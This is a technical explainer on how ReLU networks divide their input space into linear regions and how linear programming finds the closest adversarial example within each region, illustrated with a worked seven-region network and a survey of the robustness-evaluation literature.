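# Linear regions of ReLU networks and the search for the closest adversarial example by linear programming

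## What is the closest adversarial example, and why would one want to compute it?

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier labels wrongly even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier labels correctly. The standard example is a photograph, where well-chosen pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change the label a neural network gives it. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) changed an image's label from "automobile" to "truck" without changing any pixel by more than 3 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This weakness matters wherever someone has a reason to fool the classifier. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) mention self-driving cars that an attacker could cause to take unwanted actions, and malware filters that a malicious file could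 get past after a small edit.

An input may have adversarial examples at many distances. The distance to the nearest one measures how robust the classifier is at that input, because no smaller change can fool it, whatever method an attacker uses. If this distance is small, the classifier is fragile there even if every attack so far has failed.

In principle, at least, one can compute the distance to the closest adversarial example exactly for a network of ReLU units. A ReLU unit with input t outputs max(0, t), and a network of such units is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on each of many pieces of its input space. Within one piece, a linear program can find the closest adversarial example.

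### The distance

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and computes a score fⱼ(x) for each class j. The label is the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but this keeps their order, so it doesn't change the label.

Now take a seed input x that the classifier correctly assigns to class i. Its minimal adversarial distance is

d(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖, over all valid inputs x′ with fⱼ(x′) ≥ fᵢ(x′) for at least one class j ≠ i.

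This quantity is also called pointwise robustness or minimum distortion. For images, "valid" means that every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Without that limit, the closest example might contain pixels with negative brightness. The inequality allows a tie because the closest point normally lies exactly on the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal and the smallest step further changes the label. The formula does not account for the fact that image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the solution needs rounding, and rounding can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner round first and then, where necessary, repair the example by changing one pixel value at a time.

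The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change δ = x′ − x. Three are common:

- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

For a two-pixel change δ = (0.3, −0.4) they come to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

Which adversarial example is closest to a seed depends on the norm. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes, and the correct class's score exceeds the other's by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. At the seed (0.6, 0.8) this lead is 3, and the label flips once the lead falls to 0. Under ℓ2, the smallest change is perpendicular to the boundary and has length 3/√(3² + 4²) = 0.6. Under ℓ∞, the smallest change lowers both inputs by 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43. Under ℓ1, it lowers only x₂, which has the larger weight, by 3/4 = 0.75.

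None of the norms accurately measures how different two images look to people. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this but use such norms, mainly because earlier work did.

### The network

In the example one division gave the answer, because the lead was an affine function of the input. A neural network's scores are not. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write out a fully connected ReLU network layer by layer. With m hidden layers, and in slightly simpler symbols, the computation is:

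h₀ = x

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ and hₖ = max(0, zₖ), for k = 1, …, m

f(x) = Wₘ₊₁hₘ + bₘ₊₁

Each Wₖ is a matrix of weights and each bₖ is a vector of constants called biases. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed. Each entry of zₖ is the input to one hidden neuron, and the maximum acts on each entry separately. A neuron is "on" if its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on unchanged, and "off" if its input is negative, in which case it outputs 0. Without the maximum, the layers would combine into a single affine function, and the division above would be enough. Convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across an image, are also affine maps, so they fit the same scheme.

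### Linear and quadratic programs

A linear program minimises a linear objective q·v over all vectors v that satisfy the linear constraints Av ≤ r, where the vectors q and r and the matrix A are given. A quadratic program has the same sort of constraints, but its objective may also contain squares and products of the variables. The quadratic programs that arise from Euclidean distance are convex, which means that any local minimum is also the global one. Solvers reliably find the true minimum of linear programs and convex quadratic programs, up to numerical precision, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas an attack on a neural network is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

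All three norms can be minimised using linear constraints and a linear or quadratic objective, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For ℓ∞, the program minimises one extra variable e, subject to −e ≤ x′ₚ − xₚ ≤ e for every pixel p. For ℓ1, it bounds each pixel's change by a separate variable and minimises the sum of these variables. For ℓ2, it minimises the sum of the squared changes, which makes the program quadratic. The limits 0 ≤ x′ₚ ≤ 1 are already linear.

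The remaining condition, fⱼ(x′) ≥ fᵢ(x′), is harder to handle because the slope of f changes wherever a neuron switches on or off. The problem is NP-hard over the whole input space, but within a single linear region the condition is linear and a standard solver can solve the problem.

### Bounds from above and from below

Most work on adversarial examples never computes d(x). It brackets the number instead, usually from one side only.

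An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one at distance 0.12, then d(x) is at most 0.12. If it finds none within 0.1, the input may be safe to that radius, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. A failed attack guarantees nothing, as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out.

A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius, so it gives a lower bound on the distance to the closest one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) uses a typical method. For a ball around the seed input, it computes a lower bound on the right class's score and an upper bound on a wrong class's score. If the lower bound is above the upper bound for every wrong class, the ball contains no adversarial example, and a binary search then finds the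 largest radius that passes. A ball can fail this test and still contain no adversarial example, because no single input need attain both bounds. When Tjeng and colleagues compared several certificates with exact distances on small networks, the best certificate under ℓ∞ reached less than half the true distance.

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.12 and a certificate rules out any within 0.05, then d(x), the distance to the closest adversarial example, lies somewhere between the two. Computing d(x) exactly closes this gap by finding an adversarial example and proving that none is closer.

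### Gradient attacks

Three attacks often serve as benchmarks for exact methods. All three follow gradients, the directions in input space along which a score or an error measure changes fastest.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of projected gradient descent that starts at a random point within a fixed radius of the seed input, repeatedly takes steps that raise the network's error, and moves back to the nearest point in the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty that is zero once the network predicts the target class, and it repeats this for many values of the constant. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the network as affine around the current point, moves to the decision boundary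 of this approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

None of the three attacks is guaranteed to find the closest adversarial example, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge this about DeepFool. Croce and Hein compared attacks with the exact ℓ2 answer on 50 images and two small networks for which they could compute it. The attacks came fairly close on average but were far off on some images. The Carlini-Wagner examples were on average 3% and 7% farther away than the closest ones on the two networks, and about 45% farther in the worst case. DeepFool's averages were 12% and 14%, with a worst case of about 60%.

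For most networks in use, the exact distance to the closest adversarial example is unknown. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore ran 102 attack implementations and ranked each by how near it came to the smallest distances that any of them had found. This is a sensible substitute, but those distances are only upper bounds, and nobody knows how far they are above the true minimum. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) also pools attacks, and acknowledges that a high score under the usual attack suite may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, which can't be distinguished from the score alone.

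### Grading a defence

The distance to the closest adversarial example measures robustness at a single input. To evaluate a whole network, researchers fix a radius ε and compute the robust test error, which is the share of test inputs that the network already misclassifies or would misclassify after some valid change of size at most ε. Robust accuracy is one minus this error.

The usual test inputs come from two old collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all grey and 28 pixels by 28. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as automobiles and trucks. Both are tiny by present standards, but work that needs proofs still relies on them. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies formal verification to circuits inside networks, uses both. Scionis and colleagues give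 the customary radii for CIFAR-10 as 12 under ℓ1, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255, about 0.03, under ℓ∞.

For robust test error, the two bounds are reversed. Attacks give a lower bound because each success adds an input to the error count, and certificates give an upper bound because they rule inputs out. Tjeng and colleagues report a small convolutional MNIST network with an ordinary test error of 1.89%. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, projected gradient descent showed that the robust error was at least 4.11%, and the best earlier certificates showed that it was at most 5.82%. Their exact method resolved every test image and gave a robust error of 4.38%.

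Exactness matters most when an attack was used to build the defence. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary inputs. In Mądry and colleagues' min-max formulation, training seeks the weights that minimise the average error when an adversary changes each training input, within the radius, to maximise the error. In practice, a particular attack generates these changes. If the same attack is then used to test the network, the network may do well because it has learned to resist that attack and little else.

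Bastani and colleagues caught this happening on LeNet, a small MNIST network, with an ℓ∞ radius of 20 on the 0–255 scale. They compared an older attack, which uses a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, with their own, which solves a linear program. The figures are the percentages of test images for which each attack found an adversarial example within the radius:

| Network | L-BFGS attack | Linear-programming attack |
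|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32 | 7.15 |
| After two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples | 0.99 | 6.97 |
| After two rounds of training on linear-programming examples | 1.12 | 5.03 |

Training on the L-BFGS attack's examples reduced the problem by a quarter when measured with that attack, but barely at all when measured with the other. The network in the last row improved under both attacks, though again more under the one that supplied its training examples. Even 5.03% is only a lower bound on the true share, because the linear program covered one piece of the input space and one wrong class per image. A cruder attack that takes a single gradient step found only one adversarial example in the entire test set, which would have made the original LeNet look nearly perfect.

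Weak attacks can make other kinds of defence look stronger than they are, too. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image they tried.

Mądry and colleagues give the best evidence for trusting a good attack. They ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final errors clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated worse points might exist. An exact method can search for such points. On MNIST networks trained for robustness by a different method, Tjeng and colleagues found that projected gradient descent missed more adversarial examples as the radius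 grew. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, it gave a lower bound of 39.22% on the robust test error, while the exact value was 48.98%.

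## How does a ReLU network divide its input space into regions?

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is affine on each one. Each region consists of all the inputs that turn on the same set of neurons. If the input is two-dimensional, the regions can be drawn on paper.

### A network with seven regions

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of three neurons, and two classes, A and B. The inputs to the three neurons are

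z₁ = x₁ + 1, z₂ = x₂ − 1 and z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 4,

and the scores are

A = 4 + max(0, z₃) and B = max(0, z₁) + 3·max(0, z₂).

The seed input is (0, 0). At this point z₁ = 1, z₂ = −1 and z₃ = −4, so only the first neuron is on. Score A is 4 and score B is 1, so the network labels the input A.

An activation pattern lists the states of all hidden neurons, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The seed's pattern is 100. An activation region, or region for short, is the set of inputs that share one pattern. In this network each neuron switches along a straight line, and the lines x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 4 cut the plane into seven regions. In region 100, max(0, z₁) equals x₁ + 1 and the other two maxima are 0. Score A is therefore 4, score B is x₁ + 1, and A leads by 3 − x₁. The same substitution gives A's lead in the other six regions:

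| Pattern | Region | A − B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | 3 − x₁ | A where x₁ < 3, B where x₁ > 3 |
| 000 | x₁ ≤ −1, x₂ ≤ 1 | 4 | A |
| 110 | x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | 6 − x₁ − 3x₂ | A where x₁ + 3x₂ < 6, B where it is > 6 |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ −1, x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | 7 − 3x₂ | A where x₂ < 7/3, B where x₂ > 7/3 |
| 101 | x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 | x₂ − 1 | B |
| 011 | x₁ ≤ −1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 | 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ | B |
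| 111 | x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 | 2 − 2x₂ | B |

Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but no input has the pattern 001. When the first two neurons are off, z₁ and z₂ are at most 0, so z₃ = z₁ + z₂ − 4 is at most −4 and the third neuron is off too. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2021), in *Linear Program Powered Attack*, draw a very similar picture and express the missing pattern as an inequality between the neurons' states. In this example, the inequality is that the third state is at most the sum of the first two. In larger networks, most patterns are missing. Twenty neurons have over a million conceivable patterns, but twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions.

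### From a pattern to an affine map

The substitution works at any depth, and Croce and Hein write it with matrices. Run the network on an input and note the pattern. For each hidden layer k, let Sₖ be the square matrix that has the layer's 0s and 1s on its diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying zₖ by Sₖ keeps the entries of the neurons that are on and sets the rest to 0. ReLU does exactly the same to any input with this pattern, so hₖ = Sₖzₖ. (In these general formulas z₁ stands for the inputs to the whole first layer, whereas in the example it belongs to a single neuron.)

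The inputs to the first hidden layer are affine to begin with:

z₁ = V₁x + a₁, where V₁ = W₁ and a₁ = b₁.

Every later layer follows from the one before it. If zₖ = Vₖx + aₖ, then zₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Sₖ(Vₖx + aₖ) + bₖ₊₁. This is affine again, with

Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁SₖVₖ and aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Sₖaₖ + bₖ₊₁.

Repeating this step for the output layer gives the scores f(x) = Vx + a, where V = Wₘ₊₁SₘWₘ⋯S₁W₁. At the example's seed, S₁ has the diagonal (1, 0, 0), so the rows of V are (0, 0) for class A and (1, 0) for class B, and a is (4, 1). This gives the scores 4 and x₁ + 1 found above.

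The map is valid only for inputs x′ with the same pattern, and linear inequalities describe these too:

(Vₖx′ + aₖ)ᵢ ≥ 0 if neuron i of layer k is on,

(Vₖx′ + aₖ)ᵢ ≤ 0 if neuron i of layer k is off.

Each inequality confines x′ to one side of a hyperplane, a flat set one dimension lower than the input space (a line in a plane, a plane in three-dimensional space). There is one inequality per hidden neuron, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form the region, which is a polyhedron. The region is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

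The inequalities for the second layer rely on a formula that assumes the first layer's states. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid circularity by going through the layers in order. The inputs to the first layer don't depend on any pattern, so the first set of inequalities guarantees that the first layer is in the assumed state. The formula for the second layer is then correct, so the second set of inequalities guarantees that layer's state too, and so on to the last layer.

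The construction requires only an activation pattern, so it works without an input that produces that pattern. Joyce and Verschelde (2025) use this in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* to find all the regions of a network. Some patterns, such as 001 in the example, give contradictory inequalities, so their regions are empty. The time needed to try every pattern grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so Joyce and Verschelde's algorithm explores the patterns as a tree instead.

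Computing the map for a given input takes little more work than running the network once. Storing the matrices is harder, because together they have one entry for each pair of a hidden neuron and an input coordinate. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, worked with networks of up to 2.8 million neurons. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the matrices of such a network would have more than 8 billion entries. Their attack therefore never builds the matrices. It needs only products such as Vₖx, which the network's layers can compute in sequence.

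### Inputs on a boundary

Seck and colleagues define a map B from each input to its pattern. Two inputs are equivalent if B maps them to the same pattern, and the regions are the equivalence classes. Every input therefore belongs to exactly one region.

This works only if every input has a single pattern, but an entry of zₖ that is exactly 0 could count as on or off. Seck and colleagues count it as on, as do Singla and Feizi (2019) in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*. Stargalla and colleagues count it as off, and other researchers add a third symbol for it.

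The choice does not affect the scores, because a neuron with input 0 outputs 0 whether it passes its input on or blocks it. The affine maps on both sides of a boundary therefore agree there. The inequalities above include the common boundary in both regions, which is convenient for optimisation. If a region left out part of its boundary, it might contain points ever closer to the seed but no closest point. Neighbouring regions therefore share their boundary points, and a search may find the same point twice, which is harmless.

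### Redundant inequalities and unbounded regions

A region usually has fewer sides than the network has neurons. In the example, region 000 has only two sides because its third inequality, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, is redundant. The other two, x₁ ≤ −1 and x₂ ≤ 1, already imply x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022) note in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that such redundancy is typical.

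Regions can extend to infinity, and six of the seven in the example do. The exception is 110, a triangle with corners at (−1, 1), (3, 1) and (−1, 5). Ponomarchuk and colleagues use a linear program to test whether a region is bounded. Each inequality has a direction that points straight out of the region. The region is bounded if these directions span the input space and some set of positive weights makes them sum to zero. Otherwise it is unbounded. For the triangle, the directions are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), which sum to zero. For region 100, they are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No positive weights can cancel the second coordinates, and the region extends downwards without end. If a network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs, every region is therefore unbounded, because there are too few directions to span the input space.

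Unbounded regions are known to cause overconfident predictions. If no two classes have the same slopes in such a region, the network's reported probability for some class approaches 100% as almost any input in the region is scaled up, however little the input resembles the training data. Unboundedness hardly matters in the search for adversarial images, because the limits on pixel values restrict every region to a bounded one.

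### Why the cuts bend

The example's cuts are all straight because it has only one hidden layer. Cuts made by later layers generally bend. The input to a second-layer neuron is affine only within each region of the first layer, so the neuron's cut is flat inside a region but can change direction at the boundary between regions.

*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) describes these regions as nested. The first layer cuts the input space with hyperplanes, and each later layer cuts every existing region with hyperplanes of its own. Fixing the states of only the first few layers gives a larger "parent" region that contains all the regions with those states. This helps in a search because a proof that a parent contains no adversarial example also covers every region inside it.

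The cut made by a neuron in a later layer is usually called a bent hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, for almost all weights, it bends only where it meets the cut of a neuron in an earlier layer.

In the example, a second hidden layer might contain a neuron whose input is A − B. According to the table, its cut would run up the line x₁ = 3 through region 100 to the point (3, 1). There it would turn left and follow x₁ + 3x₂ = 6 across the triangle 110 to (−1, 7/3), then continue left along x₂ = 7/3 through region 010. The neuron would split each of these three regions in two and leave the other four whole.

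The actual network has no such neuron, and its output layer adds no cuts because it has no activation function, as *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) points out. But the same bent line has another meaning: it is the decision boundary between A and B. A decision boundary is flat inside each region and bends where regions meet, just as a deeper neuron's cut does. (A and B also tie along the edge between regions 101 and 111, although B wins on both sides of it. This is a coincidence, and a small change to the weights would break it.)

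A bent hyperplane can also have several disconnected parts or close up on itself. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network in which three first-layer neurons make seven regions, as in the example. The cut of a single second-layer neuron forms a closed ring through six of them, which raises the total to 13. A straight line could pass through at most four of the seven regions, because it can cross each of the three first-layer lines only once.

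### How neighbouring regions meet

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) prove in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* that the regions form a polyhedral complex, however often the cuts bend. A polyhedral complex is a collection of polyhedra in which any two that touch share an entire face, which may be a side, an edge or a corner. Square tiles in a regular grid form one, but the bricks of an ordinary wall don't, because the top of each brick touches parts of two others.

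The proof adds the neurons one at a time. The first neuron cuts the space into two halves, which share the entire cut. For each later neuron, we assume that the regions made so far fit together and consider two that share a face. The new neuron's input may follow different affine formulas in the two regions, so its cut may run through them at different angles. But the network is continuous, so both formulas give the same values on the shared face. The cuts therefore meet that face in the same place, and the smaller pieces they create still fit together.

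A facet is a flat side of a region, one dimension lower than the region. Jordan and colleagues also show that exactly one neuron usually switches when an input crosses a facet. In the example, moving up from the seed across x₂ = 1 changes the pattern from 100 to 110. Two neurons could switch together only if their cuts coincided along the whole facet, and an arbitrarily small change to the weights would normally separate them.

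Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) make "as a rule" precise in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*. They define conditions that exclude this kind of coincidence and prove that almost all fully connected ReLU networks satisfy them. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1. An algorithm that has to be correct for every network must still handle the exceptions, which are easy to build on purpose. For example, two first-layer neurons with inputs x₂ and −x₂ both switch at x₂ = 0.

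Gaines and Bi prove that the average number of neighbours per region is at most twice the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth, again for almost all weights. The example has two inputs, so the bound is 4. Its seven regions are separated by nine edges, and each edge gives a neighbour to the regions on both sides, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6. For MNIST, with its 784 pixels, the bound is 1,568. In Gaines and Bi's experiments, the average quickly approached the bound as the networks grew, and regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than other regions. A search that starts from a real image and moves from neighbour to neighbour should therefore have many possible moves at every step.

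They also bound the number of facets one has to cross to get from any region to any other. With ℓ hidden layers of at most w neurons each, the bound is (w + 1) to the power ℓ, regardless of the number of inputs. This is low for shallow networks, but even two layers of 100 neurons give a bound of 10,201 crossings.

### Competing definitions of a region

Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in 22 papers. Some definitions depend on the activation pattern of the neurons, and others depend only on the function that the network computes.

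One of their examples is a network with six hidden neurons in two layers that computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)). The function has three formulas. It equals 0 where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, it equals −x₁ where x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 0, and it equals −x₂ everywhere else. The number of regions nevertheless ranges from three to seven:

| Name | What counts as one region | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one pattern | 7 |
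| Proper activation region | The same, but only if it has full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest polyhedral complex on whose pieces the function is affine | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible connected open set on which the function is affine | 3 |
| Closed connected region | The same with a closed set of full dimension | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest possible set of full dimension on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 |

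The two extra activation regions in the first row are the halves of the line x₂ = 0. The network's first layer contains neurons with inputs x₂ and −x₂, which are both 0 only on this line. Where x₁ is negative, five of the six neurons change state together when an input crosses the line.

The next two rows follow from the part of the plane where the function equals −x₂. This part covers an angle of 225 degrees around the origin, so it isn't convex, and dividing it into convex pieces takes at least two. This network splits it into three because its neurons also switch on or off at places where the output formula doesn't change.

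Hanin and Rolnick describe a more drastic way for regions to merge. If every neuron in some layer is off, the layer outputs only zeros and the network's output no longer depends on the input, so many activation regions may become a single linear region. They add that for almost all weights, most activation regions still have different affine maps, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are similar. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) explicitly assumes that the two agree exactly.

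Confusing open and closed sets has led to mistakes. In the example, −x₁ and −x₂ are equal along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The closed connected region of −x₁ therefore includes a line that runs down the diagonal from the origin, through the middle of the area where the formula is −x₂. This set is not a union of activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues point out that an algorithm Wang published in 2022 tries to obtain closed connected regions by merging activation regions, which can't work in general. With a minor change, the algorithm counts open connected regions instead.

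Activation regions are the practical choice for finding adversarial examples because they are convex, which linear programming requires, and their inequalities follow directly from the weights. Merging regions with the same affine map could save some work, but the merged set may not be convex, as the 225-degree wedge shows. All six definitions give seven regions in the seven-region network because A − B has a different formula on each region.

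### Which other layers keep the structure

The formulas above assume fully connected layers, but practical image classifiers also contain several other kinds. Croce and colleagues sort these by whether they add cuts. Convolutional layers and average pooling, which replaces a group of numbers with its mean, add no cuts because they are affine. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, adds none either, because its constants are fixed after training. These layers only change the matrices Vₖ.

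Skip connections add the outputs of earlier layers to the input of a later one. Within a region, all these outputs are affine functions of x, and so is their sum. Joyce and Verschelde extend the layer-by-layer recursion with one extra term for each connection. The number of inequalities stays the same.

Max pooling replaces a group of numbers with the largest of them. This adds cuts because the pattern must record which number in each group is the largest. For a group of four, that takes three inequalities, each requiring the largest number to be at least as large as one of the others. The four numbers are affine functions of x inside a region, so the inequalities are linear and the region remains a polyhedron.

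Leaky ReLU, a common variant, multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. The same analysis applies, with this constant in place of each 0 on the diagonal of Sₖ. The slope of a smooth activation function, such as the logistic sigmoid, changes continuously, so a network that uses one generally has no regions on which it is exactly affine.

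## How does a linear program find the closest adversarial example inside one region?

Within one region, the condition fⱼ(x′) ≥ fᵢ(x′) is a linear inequality, like those that describe the region, so a standard solver can find the closest point that satisfies all of these inequalities.

### The program in full

Let i be the seed's correct class and j one of the wrong classes. The scores in the region are Vx′ + a. Let w be row j of V minus row i, and let β be entry j of a minus entry i. Class j then leads class i by w·x′ + β. The program that Croce and Hein solve in each region minimises ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ that satisfy three sets of constraints:

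- For every hidden neuron, its entry of Vₖx′ + aₖ is at least 0 if the neuron is on in this region, and at most 0 if it is off.
- Every pixel satisfies 0 ≤ x′ₚ ≤ 1.
- The wrong class scores at least as high as the right one: w·x′ + β ≥ 0.

The first set of constraints keeps x′ where the affine formula is valid. Without it, the solver could return a point that isn't adversarial. In the seven-region network, for example, region 101 has the formula A − B = x₂ − 1, which would put B ahead at the seed (0, 0), although the network labels the seed A. The program uses the seed x only to measure distance, so x doesn't have to lie in the region, and the same program works for any region.

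In an adversarial example, some wrong class scores at least as high as the right class. The inputs that meet this condition form a union of half-spaces, one for each wrong class. This union usually isn't convex, so a single linear program can't express it. Croce and Hein therefore solve one program per wrong class and keep the closest solution. MNIST has ten classes, so each region requires nine programs. For one of their MNIST networks, with hidden layers of 50 and 15 neurons, each program has 784 variables, 65 inequalities for the region, 1,568 for the pixel limits and one for the class.

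The network need not output class j, because if a third class scores even higher, the label is still wrong. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label needs more inequalities, because that class must score at least as high as every other class. Croce and colleagues also write out this version, which is still a linear program.

### The three norms

Region 110 of the example illustrates the program under each norm. The seed is the origin, so the changes are x₁ and x₂. The example has no pixel limits. The region's inequalities are x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, and class B scores at least as high as A where x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 6.

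Under ℓ∞, the program minimises an extra variable e subject to these four inequalities and

−e ≤ x₁ ≤ e, −e ≤ x₂ ≤ e.

The extra variable e can't be smaller than the largest change, and minimising e makes it equal to that change. The solution, (1.5, 1.5), is easy to check by hand. Neither x₁ nor x₂ exceeds e, so x₁ + 3x₂ is at most 4e. It must also be at least 6, so e is at least 1.5. The point (1.5, 1.5) gives e = 1.5 and satisfies the region's inequalities, so it is optimal.

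For the ℓ1 distance, each input has its own extra variable, and the program minimises u₁ + u₂ subject to −u₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁ and −u₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ u₂. These constraints imply that x₁ + 3x₂ is at most 3(u₁ + u₂). Since x₁ + 3x₂ must be at least 6, the distance is at least 2, and the point (0, 2) is at exactly that distance.

Under ℓ2, the quadratic program minimises x₁² + x₂², because the shortest vector also has the smallest squared length. Its solution is (0.6, 1.8), at a distance of 6/√10, or about 1.90.

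The ℓ2 problem always has a unique solution because the squared length curves upwards in every direction, but the ℓ∞ problem may have more than one solution. In the seed's own region, 100, B ties with A at x₁ = 3, and every point (3, x₂) with x₂ between −3 and 1 is equally close to the seed under ℓ∞.

Solving the programs of all seven regions gives these distances:

| Region | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Closest point under ℓ2 |
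|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (seed) | 3 | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| 000 | none | none | none | none |
| 110 | 1.5 | 1.90 | 2 | (0.6, 1.8) |
| 010 | 2.33 | 2.54 | 3.33 | (−1, 7/3) |
| 101 | 3 | 3.16 | 4 | (3, 1) |
| 011 | 5 | 5.10 | 6 | (−1, 5) |
| 111 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | (2, 2) |

The smallest number in each column is the minimal adversarial distance under that norm. Here all three minimums come from region 110, which borders the seed's region. A real network has far too many regions to list this way.

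### Keeping or eliminating the hidden layers

The program above has only the pixels as variables (plus any that the norm requires), because the matrices Vₖ express every neuron's input directly in terms of x′. The alternative is to keep the hidden layers as variables. The solver then chooses x′ together with all the zₖ and hₖ, subject to the network's own equations, h₀ = x′ and zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ. Two further conditions fix the state of each hidden neuron, with input z and output h:

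- If the neuron is on, z ≥ 0 and h = z.
- If the neuron is off, z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

In region 110, the first two neurons are on and the third is off. The class condition is h₁ + 3h₂ ≥ 4 + h₃, where each h is now the output of a single neuron. Substituting h₁ = x₁ + 1, h₂ = x₂ − 1 and h₃ = 0 turns it back into x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 6.

Seck and colleagues show that the two forms are equivalent. They obtain the second from a mixed-integer program for the whole input space, in which a variable that must be 0 or 1 represents each neuron's state. Fixing these variables to the region's pattern leaves an ordinary linear program that doesn't require computing V or a, but has many more variables than the first form. The first form needs the huge matrices described earlier. Storing only their non-zero entries saves little memory in a deep convolutional network, as Croce and colleagues point out. Each neuron there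 takes its direct input from a small patch of the previous layer, but the part of the image that affects a neuron grows with each layer, so a neuron in a late layer may depend on most of the image.

Bastani and colleagues keep the hidden variables, but their displayed rule for fixing a neuron's state appears to have its two cases swapped. In that formula, a neuron that is off passes on its negative input, and a neuron that is on outputs 0. The list above gives the correct rule. The swap is probably a misprint, because they correctly explain the method as keeping whichever of ReLU's two alternatives holds at the seed, but anyone who implements the formula as printed could get wrong results. In the example's seed region, the swapped rule would make score A equal to 4 + z₃ and score B equal to 3z₂. The program would then return the point (−1, 1), at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, as an adversarial example,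 although the network actually gives that point a score of 4 for A and 0 for B.

### Infeasible programs, ties and whole pixel values

The table has no distances for region 000 because A leads by 4 everywhere in it. No point in the region satisfies all the constraints, so the solver reports that the program is infeasible. This proves that the region contains no adversarial example of that class. Croce and Hein note that a program can be infeasible when the decision boundary does not cross the region, though they typically found an adversarial example for at least one class.

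In region 111, by contrast, B scores higher everywhere except on one edge, where the classes tie. The region's closest point to the seed under ℓ∞ is (2, 2), where B leads by 2. A point where B leads can never be the closest adversarial example overall. Since A leads at the seed, the scores must tie somewhere on the straight line between the two points, and that tie is closer to the seed. Here the tie is at (1.5, 1.5), in region 110.

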